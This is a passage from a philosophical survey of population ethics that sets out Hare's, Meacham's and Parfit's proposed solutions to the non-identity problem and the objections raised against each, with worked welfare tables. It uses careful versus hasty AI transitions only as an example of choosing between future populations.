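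The argument implies that the replacement is wrong in the equal-size case, but it doesn't apply when the populations differ in size, because it pairs people one to one. If one population has 10 billion people and the other has 100 billion, 90 billion people have no partner. In the addition case, 10 billion have none. The argument therefore avoids collapse only by leaving different-number choices open. It doesn't settle every same-number choice either. Two people at levels 90 and 10 cannot turn into two people at levels 60 and 50 without someone becoming worse off along the way, and the same is true of the reverse change.

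Harman (2015), in a review of the book, worried that the argument proves too much. Suppose that a woman could conceive a healthy child now, or wait and conceive a child who would enjoy some extra benefit. Harman thinks it is permissible for her to conceive now, but Hare's reasoning implies that doing so would be indecent. The objection is strongest if waiting would not make the woman worse off. If it would, waiting is worse for somebody, and Hare's assumption about decency no longer applies in the same simple way.

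### Losing Jack along the way

The best-known objection comes from Chappell (2011), who asks us in *Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts* to suppose that Jack already exists and that his parents love him. Some world in the series is the last to contain a counterpart of Jack. His parents would prefer that world to the actual one, since Jack is better off in it. But the next world contains a slightly better-off person who is not their Jack. They could reasonably prefer the last world with Jack to this next one, and if they do, the chain of preferences breaks.

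Hare replied in the comments on Chappell's post by distinguishing two attitudes. A mother who knows that she has Jack may wish for a world that contains him rather than a happier world that does not. Hare called this wishful favouring and did not object to it. Active favouring concerns what she would choose if she could bring about either of two neighbouring worlds but did not know which was actual. She would still know that her child, whoever it was, would be better off in the later world, so choosing the earlier one would show a lack of concern for that child.

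Hare then argued that active favouring is transitive, because our reasons for bringing about an outcome do not depend on which outcome we think is actual. So a woman who could have either Jack or Jill should choose to have Jill. If she has Jack, she can still celebrate his birthdays and be glad that she did not wait, so the objection from parental love has little force against the equal-size case. When the choice is made before anyone in either population exists, nobody is yet attached to them.

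Chappell found Hare's case for each single step fairly convincing, but not the claim about transitivity. In *Option-Dependent Preferences* (2011), he imagines four buttons that would each create a different baby: Jack, two intermediate babies and Jill. If all four buttons work, we should choose Jill. Jack's interests count against creating him when we could instead create the first intermediate baby, his better-off counterpart, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. But if only the buttons for Jack and Jill work, the intermediate babies cannot exist, so we need not consider their interests. Nobody who could exist would be better off if we chose Jill, so we may choose either.

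The equal-size case is like the one with two working buttons, since only two populations are possible. If Chappell is right, the morphing argument fails there.

The view Chappell describes conflicts with a principle Hare defended, that removing an option we would not have chosen anyway should make no difference to our choice. With four buttons we must create Jill, but if someone disconnects the two middle buttons, which we were never going to press, we may create Jack. Chappell calls this view curious but defends it on the ground that the extra options bring in extra people to whom we owe consideration. Someone already committed to the narrow principle can accept this, so the argument won't convert them, but it is a considerable objection for anyone less committed.

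Hare also gave a version for people who believe that identity is strict and does not come down to similarity. It relies on the principle that a rational person's preferences depend only on what outcomes are like, not on which individuals are in them. Chappell's counterexample, in *Anti-Haecceitism and Personal Concerns* (2011), is a universe with two symmetrical halves, so that each child has an exact duplicate. Someone is going to torture either a parent's child or the duplicate, and the parent could reasonably prefer severe torture for the duplicate to mild torture for his or her own child. This preference does seem reasonable, but again because of the parent's bond with one child. The example gives us no reason to favour one set of strangers over another.

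### Johansson's compound victim

Even if Clare's choice is de dicto worse for her child, "her child" in this sense refers to a role, which cannot suffer. No individual ends up worse off, and some philosophers think that a wrong of this kind needs a victim. Parfit had similarly argued in 2011 that what he called a general person, a group of possible people one of whom will exist, is no more an individual than the Average American is.

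Johansson (2018), in *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases*, looks for an individual who really would be worse off. In his example, Wilma conceives Will, whose life is barely worth living, when she could have waited and had the much happier Liam. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, believe that merely possible people exist, though not as people or physical things. If so, Liam exists in this sense even though Wilma never conceives him. There may then also be an object, which Johansson calls William, that has both Will and Liam as parts, just as Will has an upper and a lower half.

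William has Will's body and brain, so he presumably has Will's experiences and level of welfare. If Wilma had waited, Liam would have been William's physical part, and William would have had Liam's much higher level. William himself is therefore worse off because of what Wilma did. Unlike Hare's de dicto harm, this harms a particular individual.

In the equal-size case, we can combine each person in one population with a different person in the other, which gives 10 billion compounds that fall from level 80 to level 40. But we can also combine people in many other ways. Johansson accepts that if William exists, so do vast numbers of overlapping compounds, and that Wilma harms many of them. He replies that philosophers who believe in temporal parts already accept something similar, since they think that when a person suffers at noon, the part of that person that exists only today suffers too.

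The abundance of compounds causes more trouble when the populations differ in size. Johansson concedes that a compound of an actual person and a merely possible happy person would be better off if the possible person also existed, because it would then contain two happy lives. In the addition case, then, leaving out the extra 10 billion people harms such compounds. If a compound's welfare is the sum of its members' welfare, a compound of one person at level 80 and ten of the possible people at level 40 would gain from the larger-population replacement, rising from 80 to 400. A compound of one person from each population would lose. The compound of everyone who could exist would have a level equal to total welfare, so anyone who gave that compound priority would return to the total view.

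Johansson thinks that a duty to create happy people would be easier to accept if failing to create them made a real individual worse off. But he doesn't believe that merely possible people exist, so he doesn't accept the compound view. He suspects that either Boonin is right to deny that Wilma acts wrongly or an impersonal principle is true.

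## Minimizing harm to counterparts: Meacham's view, 2012

Hare's morphing argument pairs people one to one, so it can't compare populations of different sizes. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (2012), Meacham also pairs the people in one outcome with those in another, but he adds a rule for anyone left unpaired. He was answering Parfit's challenge in *Reasons and Persons* to find a theory that solves the non-identity problem, avoids the Repugnant and Absurd Conclusions, and resolves the Mere Addition Paradox, a puzzle about adding people with worthwhile lives to a population.

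Meacham's view combines a rule for minimizing harm with an account of which people in one outcome are the counterparts of people in another. The rule is much less controversial than the account, but without the account it cannot explain what is wrong with the replacement.

### Harm as a shortfall from the best available level

A person's peak, as Meacham calls it, is the highest welfare level they have in any outcome the agent could bring about. An option harms a person by the amount their welfare in its outcome falls below their peak, and the option's total harm is the sum of these shortfalls for everyone who exists in that outcome. An option is permissible if and only if no other available option does less total harm. Meacham assumes that the agent knows the outcome of each option.

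Meacham's view uses a broader notion of harm than the ordinary one. A person at level 90 has suffered 5 units of harm if some available option would have put them at 95, even if nobody was likely to choose it.

Suppose that Ann and Bob could both be at level 10, or Ann could be at 15 and Bob at 0. The equal outcome involves 5 units of harm, because Ann falls 5 short of her peak. The unequal outcome involves 10, because Bob falls 10 short of his. The agent must therefore choose the equal outcome, which also has the greater total welfare. Minimizing harm always maximizes total welfare when the same people exist whatever the agent does. Total harm is the sum of everyone's peaks minus the sum of their actual levels. Since the sum of the peaks is then the same for every option, the option with the least harm has the most welfare.

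If someone exists in only some of the outcomes, Meacham assigns them a level of zero in the others, but only to find their peak. Someone with a miserable life at level −5 therefore has a peak of zero, and creating them does 5 units of harm. Someone with a happy life at level 5 has a peak of 5, and creating them does no harm. Not creating the happy person does no harm either, because only people who exist in an outcome contribute to its harm.

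The rule therefore gives us a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. Defenders of Hare's account had to assume this asymmetry separately. In Meacham's view, it follows from the zero assigned to non-existence, although Broome's objection to comparing existence with non-existence applies to that zero too.

Meacham's view also implies a strict asymmetry. If an agent can create either nobody or two people, one at level 5 and the other at −5, the agent must create nobody, however high the happy person's level is raised. Critics have replied that both options should be permissible, and that the agent should be required to create the pair if the happy person is better off by more than the other is badly off. Meacham did not share this intuition. He accepted that a deity should not add two people to a flourishing world if one of them would have a life slightly worse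 than nothing, however happy the other would be.

### Why ordinary identity is not enough

In the equal-size case, nobody exists in both outcomes. If we compare each person only with himself or herself, the people at level 40 are at their peak, since their alternative is non-existence, which counts as zero. The people at level 80 are also at their peak, so neither option harms anyone and the agent may choose either. The same is true in the larger-population case.

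Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, makes the same point with a choice between creating Eve at level 1 and creating a different person at level 10. The rule permits both, because it would forbid creating Eve at level 1 only if Eve herself could have been at level 10. So under ordinary identity, harm minimization is a quantitative version of the narrow principle, and it gives no reason against a hasty AI transition that replaces one set of future people with another. Meacham changes this verdict by comparing each person with a counterpart, who may be a different person.

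### Counterparts and the four conditions

Meacham started from David Lewis's counterpart theory, a theory of what it means to say that things could have gone differently for someone. On Lewis's theory, Bob exists only in the actual world, but other possible worlds may contain his counterparts, who are people who resemble him in the relevant respects. The claim that Bob could have been a plumber is true if one of those counterparts is a plumber.

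The relevant respects depend on the conversation. If we are discussing how a mother could have given her child a better start, we may treat the child she would have had later as a counterpart of the child she has now, but we may not if we are discussing eggs and sperm. Lewis accepted this flexibility, but it is awkward in ethics, because whether a 14-year-old girl acts wrongly by having a child now should not depend on how people talk about her. Meacham therefore looked for a fixed way of matching people for moral purposes, one that would agree reasonably well with our intuitions about who is who and give plausible verdicts when combined with the rule about harm.

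He proposed that we match the people in each available outcome to the people in each of the others under four conditions:

1. **One-to-one.** Each person has at most one counterpart in the other outcome, and no two people share one.
2. **Existing people match themselves.** Anyone who exists before the choice has as a counterpart someone with exactly the same history up to that time.
3. **Saturation.** As many people as possible have counterparts.
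4. **Least harm.** Among the matchings that satisfy the other conditions, we use one that gives the outcome the lowest total harm.

Meacham calls such a matching a saturating counterpart relation. If a person has no counterpart in some outcome, we use zero for that outcome when we work out their peak, as before.

The fourth condition matters when one population is larger. Suppose an agent could create either one person at level 10, or one at level 10 and another at level 5. When we assess the larger population, one of its members must have the lone person as a counterpart. The fourth condition selects the member at level 10, because then nobody falls short, whereas the member at level 5 would fall 5 short of the lone person's level. When we assess the smaller population, either match will do, since nobody in the larger one is above 10, so both options are permissible.

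We have to match the populations separately in each direction, because the matching that minimizes harm in one direction may not minimize it in the other. One person can therefore be another's counterpart without the reverse being true. Identity doesn't allow this, but Lewis's resemblance relation already did.

### The young mother and the huge population

Meacham's view implies, as most people would expect, that the 14-year-old girl in Parfit's case ought to wait to have a child. Suppose the girl is at level 10 whether she has a child now or waits until she is 21. A child born now would be at level 5, and a child born later at level 10. The girl already exists, so she is matched with herself. Each outcome contains one other person, and saturation requires us to match the two children. The child born now is therefore harmed, because it is 5 below its peak, while waiting harms no one.

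Meacham thought this also vindicated our first reaction, that the girl's decision will be worse for her child. Hare would read that claim de dicto. But Parfit had added that by waiting she could give "him" a better start, which Meacham thought suggested a de re reading. Meacham argued that the remark can be true on that reading if we match people as his conditions require. He added that his view gives the same verdict whichever explanation is correct.

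For the Repugnant Conclusion, Meacham compared 10 people at level 100 with any number of different people at level 1. With ordinary identity, neither option does harm, however many people are at level 1. We therefore don't have to choose the huge population, but we are permitted to, and most people would reject that too. With saturating counterparts, 10 of the people at level 1 are matched with the 10 at level 100. Each is 99 units worse off than their counterpart, for a total of 990 units of harm. The others have no counterparts and add nothing. Choosing the smaller population does no harm, so we must choose it.

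The harm is 990 units whether a million or a trillion people live at level 1, because only 10 of them can have counterparts.

The view avoids the Absurd Conclusion even more simply, because the four conditions don't depend on when future people live. If two outcomes contain the same number of future people at the same levels of well-being, we can match each person with someone equally well off in the other outcome, so neither outcome harms anyone.

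### The three test cases

| Case | Harm done by the first outcome | Harm done by the second outcome | Permissible | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-size | 0 | 400 billion | Only the first | The first is better |
| Larger-population | 0 | 400 billion | Only the first | The second is better |
| Addition | 0 | 0 | Both | The second is better |

In the equal-size case, each of the 10 billion people at level 40 has a counterpart at level 80, so each falls 40 short and the total harm is 400 billion. In the larger-population case, 10 billion of the 100 billion people have counterparts at level 80, and the other 90 billion add no harm, so the total is again 400 billion. In the addition case, everyone is at level 80, so nobody falls short.

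Meacham's view therefore implies that both replacements are wrong, without being equivalent to the total view. It also improves on the average form of Parfit's principle, since adding people at level 79 to a population at level 80 does no harm. But if the extra 10 billion people were at level −40, creating them would do 400 billion units of harm, because their peak would be zero.

Meacham's view always agrees with the total view when every available outcome contains the same number of people. We can minimize harm among future people by matching the best-off of them in each outcome with the best-off in the others, the next best-off with the next, and so on. Existing people match themselves. The sum of the peaks is then the same for every option, just as when the same people exist in every outcome, so the option with the least harm has the greatest total welfare. Meacham's view also satisfies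 Parfit's No-Difference View in these choices.

### A thousand people instead of ten billion

Meacham's view can require us to choose a much smaller population whose members are only slightly better off. Suppose we could bring about either 10 billion future people at level 80 or 1,000 different people at level 81. If we choose the larger population, 1,000 of its members are each 1 unit worse off than their counterparts in the smaller one, so we do 1,000 units of harm. Choosing the smaller population does no harm, so Meacham's view requires it. For the same reason, the view would require us to create one person at level 81 rather than the 10 billion.

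It is hard to believe that the view forbids creating 10 billion people with excellent lives because a tiny fraction of them would be very slightly worse off than some strangers. If it used ordinary identity instead of counterparts, harm minimization would at least permit either population. The matching rules out 10 billion people at level 80 for the same reason it rules out 100 billion people at level 40, which is that people without counterparts count for nothing if their lives are worth living.

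A defender could point out that 1,000 units is very little harm when so many people are involved. If choosing the smaller population also made each of 8 billion existing people worse off by a thousandth of a unit, it would do 8 million units of harm, and the larger population would be required instead. In practice, effects on existing people would often determine which population is required. But the view would then give the right answer for an irrelevant reason. If existing people are unaffected, it still requires us to give up nearly 10 billion excellent lives for a gain of one unit each to a thousand replacements.

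This is hard to repair without losing the verdict about the larger-population case. If every unmatched happy person counted in favour of an outcome by some fixed amount, however small, enough people at level 40 would outweigh any shortfall. Enough people at level 1 would do so too, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return.

### When another option changes what is permissible

Suppose a couple can either have no child or have a child at level 5. Neither option does any harm, so both are permissible. Now suppose they could also give the same child a life at level 10 without making anyone else worse off. Having the child at level 5 now does 5 units of harm, so it is no longer permissible, although having no child still is.

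Meacham's view violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle in decision theory that the relative merits of two options should not depend on what other options are available. Applied to permissibility, the principle implies that if two options are both permissible in one choice, they are either both permissible or both impermissible in any other choice that includes them.

One could save the principle by describing outcomes in more detail. Melinda Roberts has suggested that an outcome includes facts about what the agent could have done instead. Having a child at level 5 when nothing better was possible is then a different outcome from having the child at level 5 when level 10 was possible, and the principle does not apply. Meacham saw that this makes the principle empty, since the same outcome could never occur in two different choices. He preferred to argue that we should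 give up the principle, using the Mere Addition Paradox. His version has three populations:

- A contains 10 people at level 10.
- A+ contains 10 people at level 10 and 10 more at level 5.
- B contains 20 people at level 9.

If only A and A+ are available, either seems permissible, since the extra people in A+ have worthwhile lives and nobody is worse off. If only A+ and B are available, B seems required, because it has the same number of people, who are much better off on average. If only A and B are available, many people think A is required, for the same reason they reject the Repugnant Conclusion.

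These judgements conflict with independence when all three populations are available. A+ is impermissible because B is available, and B is impermissible because A is available. A must be permissible if and only if A+ is, so A is impermissible too, leaving no permissible option. Meacham proved that any theory that accepts these judgements and holds that every choice includes a permissible option must violate independence.

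Meacham's own view implies all three judgements. When only A and A+ are available, neither does any harm. When only A+ and B are available, A+ does 40 units of harm and B does 10. When only A and B are available, A does no harm and B does 10 units. When all three are available, A does no harm, A+ does 40 units and B does 10, so A is required.

Meacham's argument is a good defence of the idea that permissibility partly depends on the available options. Chappell's example of the four baby buttons also relies on the thought that extra options can give someone a new complaint. For instance, if the couple in the first example could easily have given their child a life twice as good, it is natural to think they have no excuse for not doing so. But anyone who accepts the total view will reject the judgement that A is required over B, and so doesn't need to give up independence. Meacham's argument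 also doesn't show that permissibility depends on other options in the way his rule implies.

James Patten suggested the following case to Meacham. An agent can create nobody, two people at levels 5 and 10, or two people at levels 6 and 9. The worse-off person in each pair is the counterpart of the worse-off person in the other, and likewise for the better-off people. Each pair includes one person who is 1 unit worse off than their counterpart, so creating either pair does 1 unit of harm. Creating nobody does no harm and is therefore required. Yet if either pair were the only alternative to creating nobody, creating that pair would be permissible.

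Meacham answered that we find this strange only because we go back to assuming independence. He compared it with a choice between creating nobody, two people at welfare levels 5 and 10, or two people at levels 10 and 20. Creating the first pair is permissible if the only alternative is to create nobody, but seems wrong when we could create the happier pair. So we cannot infer that an option that is permissible among fewer alternatives is still permissible when more are added.

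That is true, but when the happier pair is available, the agent can avoid falling short by choosing that pair. In Patten's case, whichever pair the agent creates, someone will be 1 unit below a level they could have reached only if someone else were worse off. It is hard to see why having two equally good ways to create happy people should make it wrong to create any. On a larger scale, the same reasoning can require an empty future even if everyone who might have lived would have had an excellent life.

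Thomas suggests that if an option is permissible in a two-way choice against each of the others, it should be permissible when all of them are available. In Patten's case, this principle permits all three options. In Meacham's comparison it permits creating nobody or creating the happier pair, and in the Mere Addition Paradox it permits A. We can therefore accept all the judgements Meacham used to defend his view without accepting his verdict about Patten's case.

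### Ross's three options

Thomas's clearest example of the problem comes from Ross's *Rethinking the person-affecting principle* (2015). In the example, Adam will exist under all three options and Eve under only two.

| Option | Adam's level | Eve's level | Harm to Adam | Harm to Eve | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 10 | Does not exist | 10 | None | 10 |
| Both at 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
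| Adam sacrificed for Eve | −200 | 100 | 220 | 0 | 220 |

Putting both people at level 20 seems clearly best. It is better for Adam than being alone, and it gives Eve a good life without making Adam suffer terribly. Harm minimization even requires it when only one of the other two options is available. Choosing Adam alone would leave him 10 units worse off, and sacrificing him would leave him 220 units worse off to spare Eve a shortfall of 80.

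But when all three options are available, the rule requires leaving Adam alone at level 10. The terrible option raises Eve's peak to 100, so giving her a life at level 20 now counts as 80 units of harm. Without the terrible option, which nobody should choose anyway, the agent would again be required to create Eve and make Adam better off. Thomas reports that Tatjana Višak, in unpublished work, has raised this case against Meacham's version of the view. Changing the matching does not help, because Adam already exists and must be matched with himself, so Eve, the only other person, can only be matched with herself.

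The cause is the same as in Patten's case. Eve can fall short of her peak only if she exists, so not creating her avoids the shortfall but does her no good. The rule also treats her failure to reach level 100 as a reason against creating her at level 20, although the only way to put her at 100 was to ruin Adam's life. Meacham's point about independence does not answer this objection, because his rule chooses an option in the Mere Addition Paradox that is permissible in every pairwise comparison, but in Ross's case it forbids the option that beats each alternative in such a comparison.

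McDermott proposed a similar view in 1982 and later revised it to permit both leaving Adam alone and putting both people at 20. Thomas considers the revision more plausible but still mistaken, because an option should be required if we ought to choose it over each of the others.

Harm minimization has one advantage over such pairwise comparisons: it always gives an answer. Suppose that Adam could be alone at level 100, that Adam, Eve and Cain could all be at 105, or that Adam could be at 95 with the other two at 125. When the options are taken two at a time, the rule requires the second over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third. A principle that selects the option that wins every pairwise comparison therefore selects nothing. Minimizing total harm across all three still gives an answer. The options do 5, 40 and 10 units of harm respectively, so Adam should be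 alone. In Ross's case, however, the answer it gives is wrong.

### Whether the harm happens to anyone in particular

Meacham proposed that we assess his matching together with the harm rule, partly by whether the combination gives plausible verdicts. Koehler (2021), in *Critical summary of Meacham's "Person-affecting views and saturating counterpart relations"*, objected that the condition about least harm looks designed to spare the view from problems and has little appeal of its own. Saturation raises a similar worry. Two people born centuries from now under different policies may have nothing in common except that each belongs to a population we want to compare, so it is unclear why one of them should have a complaint because the other would have been happier.

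Wrigley (2006), in *Genetic Selection and Modal Harms*, had already used counterparts to discuss parents who use genetic screening before conception. The usual argument that such choices cannot harm a child relies on Saul Kripke's view that a person's origin is essential to them, so that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm. Wrigley rejected this view and argued that a child can claim to have been harmed if a counterpart would have had better genes. The connection between counterparts is closer in this case because two possible children of the same parents can resemble each other in many ways, so it is at least natural to describe one as how the other might have been.

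Shamik Dasgupta has also argued that the non-identity problem depends on essentialism, the doctrine that people have some features they could not have lacked. This is a fair challenge to Parfit's starting point. If it is not a deep fact that Clare's later child would have been someone else, it may be a mistake to let so much depend on it. But rejecting essentialism is not enough to support Meacham's matching, because we would still need a reason to think that a person at level 40 could have been one particular stranger at level 80 and not any of the others.

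Meacham said that people who do not want to change their views about who could have been whom could keep Lewis's ordinary counterparts for questions such as whether Bob could have been a plumber. They would use a separate relation, which he called counterpart*, when applying the rule about harm. The two relations would agree in most everyday cases and differ where his conditions require it. He conceded that the result might be only "person-affecting-ish", but thought a view that solves Parfit's problems would be interesting whatever we call it. People who reject counterpart theory entirely can also use the procedure, though he accepted that they would have less reason to.

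This reply preserves the verdicts but gives up much of their explanation. If the child at level 5 could not have been the child at level 10, then the counterpart* relation doesn't show that anything was worse for that child. We would be counting a shortfall as though something had been worse for the child, which is close to Parfit's Principle Q with an added rule for unequal numbers.

The matching makes it doubtful that the view is about particular people, even on the more ambitious interpretation. In the larger-population case, 10 billion of the 100 billion people at level 40 suffer harm, but any 10 billion could be the ones harmed, since everyone is at the same level. Meacham thought this didn't matter because every permitted matching leads to the same verdict. But it means that there are 400 billion units of harm and no fact about who suffers them.

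The matching can also ignore people's actual identities. Suppose that Ann and Bob, who do not exist yet, will be at levels 80 and 40 under one policy and at 40 and 80 under another. Ann is worse off under the second policy. But the fourth condition matches Ann at level 40 with Bob at level 40, so neither policy harms anyone. This may be the right result if we care only about how many people live at each level, but we would not expect it from a view concerned with how things go for Ann. Meacham allowed that extra conditions, applied before the one about least harm, could make the matching fit our intuitions better.

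Thomas doesn't find Meacham's exact conditions especially compelling, but sees some value in being able to choose the counterpart relation. He describes an example from Boonin in which someone creates a horse with a good but fairly low-welfare life instead of a much happier human. This doesn't seem wrong, or at least not as wrong as giving one person a much worse life than they could have had. If both the horse and the human matter morally, saturation would match them and count the difference in welfare as harm. A relation that matched humans only with other humans would avoid this.

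A more selective counterpart relation might be easier to believe, but it might no longer support the verdict about the equal-size case. If counterparts must have the same parents, for example, we can still match Clare's two possible children, but not the people who would live centuries after a careful AI transition with those who would live centuries after a hasty one. Hardly anyone that far in the future would have the same parents in both cases. Harm minimization would then permit either transition, as it does with ordinary identity.

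## Parfit's return to the wide principle, 2013–2017

Meacham needed counterparts because he measured harm as a shortfall from some other level. If a life can be good for the person living it whatever the alternative was, we can compare two populations without matching people in one to people in the other. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, defended the idea that a life can be good in this way, and Parfit used it to revive the wide principle he had given up in 1984. Parfit submitted his paper, which he regarded as unfinished, on 1 January 2017 and died early the next morning. McMahan edited it for publication. It has no conclusion, and Parfit only began to develop the final version of his principle.

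### Existential benefits

McMahan accepts the usual argument that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. But we can say that a person's life is good for them without that comparison. McMahan calls this good an existential benefit, and the badness of a wretched life an existential harm. Ordinary benefits go to people who will exist whether or not we provide the benefits.

Parfit defended existential benefits by distinguishing two kinds of goodness. How good a weightlifter is depends only on how much he or she can lift, while how good a sports team is depends on how it does against other teams. People who deny that existing can be a benefit treat all benefits as comparative, like the goodness of a team. Parfit thought most benefits were more like the weightlifter's strength. Having friends, for example, is better than having none, but it is also good in itself.

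His main example was Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. It would clearly be worse if Sam existed. If all harms were comparative, we could not explain this by appealing to what is bad for Sam, because if he never existed, there would be no one for whom that was better. Parfit's explanation was that Sam's life would be bad for him. We harm existing people if we fill their lives with suffering, and creating Sam to live such a life would be no less bad for him. Parfit added that if a wretched life can be bad for someone without being worse for them than never existing, a happy life can be good for someone in the same way.

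It is hard to accept this account of harms but reject the parallel account of benefits. A critic would do better to reject both and say that Sam's suffering makes the world worse even though we haven't harmed him. Parfit replied that we don't need an impersonal principle to explain the case. This reply is enough for someone who wants to explain the value of outcomes by what is good or bad for people, but it doesn't refute the critic.

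Even if existential benefits are real, we may have no reason to confer them. McMahan distinguishes two kinds of weight they could have. They have cancelling weight if the good things in a life make up for the bad, and reason-giving weight if they count in favour of creating the person. Narveson could accept existential benefits and still be neutral about making happy people, if they had only cancelling weight.

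McMahan argues that the good in a life can cancel at least some of the bad. Suppose we can give birth control to only one of two couples. One couple would have a child who lived for two years in almost constant pain. The other would have a child who lived happily for more than 80 years, but whose ordinary pains added up to slightly more than the first child's. If the good in a life cancelled none of the bad, we ought to prevent the happy life.

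He also thinks that existential benefits have some reason-giving weight. If we must create either one person who will live happily to 80 or another who will live equally happily to 60, the extra twenty years seem to favour creating the first, even though they cancel no further harm. Most people agree, yet deny that we have any reason to create the longer-lived person rather than nobody. McMahan finds this combination puzzling. A person who picks the best apples need not pick as many as possible, but someone with no reason to pick apples has no reason to pick better ones.

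### The comparative view of benefit

Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that every claim about what is good is a claim about what is better than what. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. Calling a life good might mean that it is better for the person to go on living than to die now, or that it is better that the person lives than that they never lived. Broome shows that Parfit meant neither in 1984.

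The best interpretation Broome can find is that a good life is better than an empty one, which contains no pleasure, pain, or anything else that makes a life go well or badly. But Broome thinks we might plausibly say that it would have been better if someone with an empty life, such as a person who is unconscious from birth to death, had never lived. If so, a life can be slightly better than empty even though it isn't good that someone lives it.

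This matters more when the two populations differ in size. In the equal-size case, we only need to know that lives at level 80 are better than lives at level 40, and Broome agrees that we can rank lives. In the larger-population case, the total benefit depends on where we put the zero. If we measured benefits from level 36, the 10 billion people at level 80 would receive 44 units each, or 440 billion. The 100 billion at level 40 would receive 4 units each, or 400 billion, so the smaller population would have the greater total.

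Other philosophers have challenged Broome's claim that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Better to be than not to be?*, defend such comparisons by explaining value in terms of the attitudes it is fitting to have. *Glad to be alive* (2023) also defends them for people who do exist.

In *Comparing existence and non-existence*, Greaves and Cusbert (2021) criticize the argument that we cannot compare existing with never existing because merely possible people do not exist. They object that this argument would imply that no world is better than any other for anyone. They suggest that when we say one outcome is better for a person, we are comparing two possible lives, or ways things might go for that person. This explains how comparisons can involve people who don't exist, but leaves open whether existing can be better than never existing.

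Rabenberg (2024) also challenges the noncomparative sense of "good for". *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone* argues that nothing is good for anyone in this sense, though one outcome may still be better for someone than another. If Rabenberg and Broome are both right, existing is neither good for people nor better for them, so there are no existential benefits. We could still say that it is worse if worse lives replace better ones, but this would be an impersonal principle like Parfit's Q.

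### Why Parfit rejected narrow and two-tier views

In Parfit's 2017 wording of the Wide Principle, one of two outcomes is "in one way worse if this outcome would be less good for people", meaning that it would benefit people less than the other would. Parfit contrasted this with a Weak Narrow Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people. The two principles can conflict only when some people exist in just one of the outcomes.

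The two-tier view lies between these principles. It accepts existential benefits but gives them less weight than benefits that make someone better off than they would otherwise have been. McMahan, who had suggested a view of this kind, compared extending a future person's life from 60 years to 80 with ensuring that someone who lives to 80 exists in place of a different person who would live to 60. On Parfit's No-Difference View, these are equally good. But if we choose the replacement, the person whose life we could have extended dies at 60, and can truly say that the other choice would have given them twenty more years and been worse for nobody. If we extend that person's life instead, nobody can make this complaint. McMahan took this as some evidence that purely existential benefits matter less.

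Parfit's Case Two is an objection to both the narrow and the two-tier views. It has three outcomes. The numbers are years of life, and each year is equally good.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | Never exists | 60 |
| C | Never exists | 60 | 80 |

Only Tom exists in both A and B, and A is worse for him. On the Weak Narrow Principle, A is therefore worse than B if nothing else matters. In the same way, B is worse than C because it is worse for Harry, and C is worse than A because it is worse for Dick, so each outcome is worse than one of the others.

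The two-tier view leads to the same circle. B gives Tom 20 more years than A does. A gives Dick an existential benefit of 80 years, and B gives Harry one of 60, so A provides 20 more years of existential benefit. If we discount existential benefits, however small the discount, Tom's 20 years count for more, and B is better than A. The same calculation makes C better than B and A better than C. Each outcome gives one person 80 years and another 60, so on the Wide Principle all three are equally good.

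Case Three has another chain of overlapping lives.

| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 50 | Never exists | Never exists |
| E | Never exists | 60 | 25 | Never exists |
| F | Never exists | Never exists | 30 | 10 |

D is worse than E for Kate, and E is worse than F for Ruth. But D is obviously the best outcome and F the worst, since people live for 120 years in total in D, 85 in E and 40 in F. The narrow principle goes wrong because it ignores everyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes compared. When D is compared with E, it counts the ten years Kate loses in D but not the difference between Mary's 70 years in D and Ruth's 25 in E.

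Parfit thought Case Three showed decisively that the Weak Narrow Principle is false. But the principle as he stated it implies only that D is worse than E in one way, which seems true, since Kate dies ten years earlier in D. The case is decisive only against people who think nothing else counts. A two-tier view can rank the outcomes correctly. Mary's existential benefit is 45 years greater than Ruth's, which outweighs Kate's ten years if existential benefits have more than about 22% of the weight of ordinary ones. Case Two is therefore the more serious objection to McMahan's suggestion.

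In Case Six, many people have a very high quality of life in one outcome, and the same number of entirely different people have lives barely worth living in the other. The Weak Narrow Principle gives no reason to prefer either outcome, but on the Wide Principle the second is much worse because it gives people much smaller existential benefits. The equal-size case is a milder example. On the two-tier view, the replacement is also worse in both cases, because every benefit is existential and a discount on existential benefits does not change which outcome provides more. The discount would matter if existing people had to make a sacrifice to prevent the replacement.

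### Temkin's reply

The philosopher Larry Temkin suggested a way to avoid the circle in Case Two. If only A and B are possible, A is worse, because it is worse for Tom and better for nobody. If C is also possible, each outcome is worse for one person than one of the other outcomes would be, and by the same amount, so all three are equally good.

Parfit answered that how good an outcome is cannot depend on what we can bring about. It would be better if ten people survived than if five did, whether or not anyone could save them. This example does not test Temkin's idea directly, because adding options does not change anyone's complaints in it. But Temkin's suggestion does have the strange consequence that A could be worse than B today and just as good tomorrow, only because someone had found a way to bring about C.

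Parfit was more sympathetic to the same idea about acts. Suppose we could either save a stranger at great risk to our own life or do nothing. Doing nothing would not be wrong. But if we could save two strangers at the same risk, it would be wrong to take the risk and save only one. What we may do can therefore depend on our other options. Temkin could say that when only A and B are possible, we ought to choose B because Tom would have a justified complaint about A, but that when all three are possible, no such complaint would be justified.

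This leaves room for views such as Meacham's, which are about what is permissible rather than which outcome is better. Parfit illustrated the difference with Jack, who is about to die at 70. We can either give him one more year or cause someone who will live to 80 to be born later, instead of someone else who would live to 60. Parfit thought it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack, even though this makes the outcome worse. But he warned that if each generation favoured existing people in this way, together they could keep lowering the quality of later lives and "wreck the Earth".

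### Evidence about what people think

Doolabh and colleagues' survey also offers some evidence about whether people accept the No-Difference View. The researchers asked respondents to choose between two programmes for reducing disabilities caused by the Zika virus. Mosquito repellent would protect children who were going to be born anyway. Contraception would delay pregnancies, so that different, healthy children would be born. The researchers described the programmes as equally effective and expensive.

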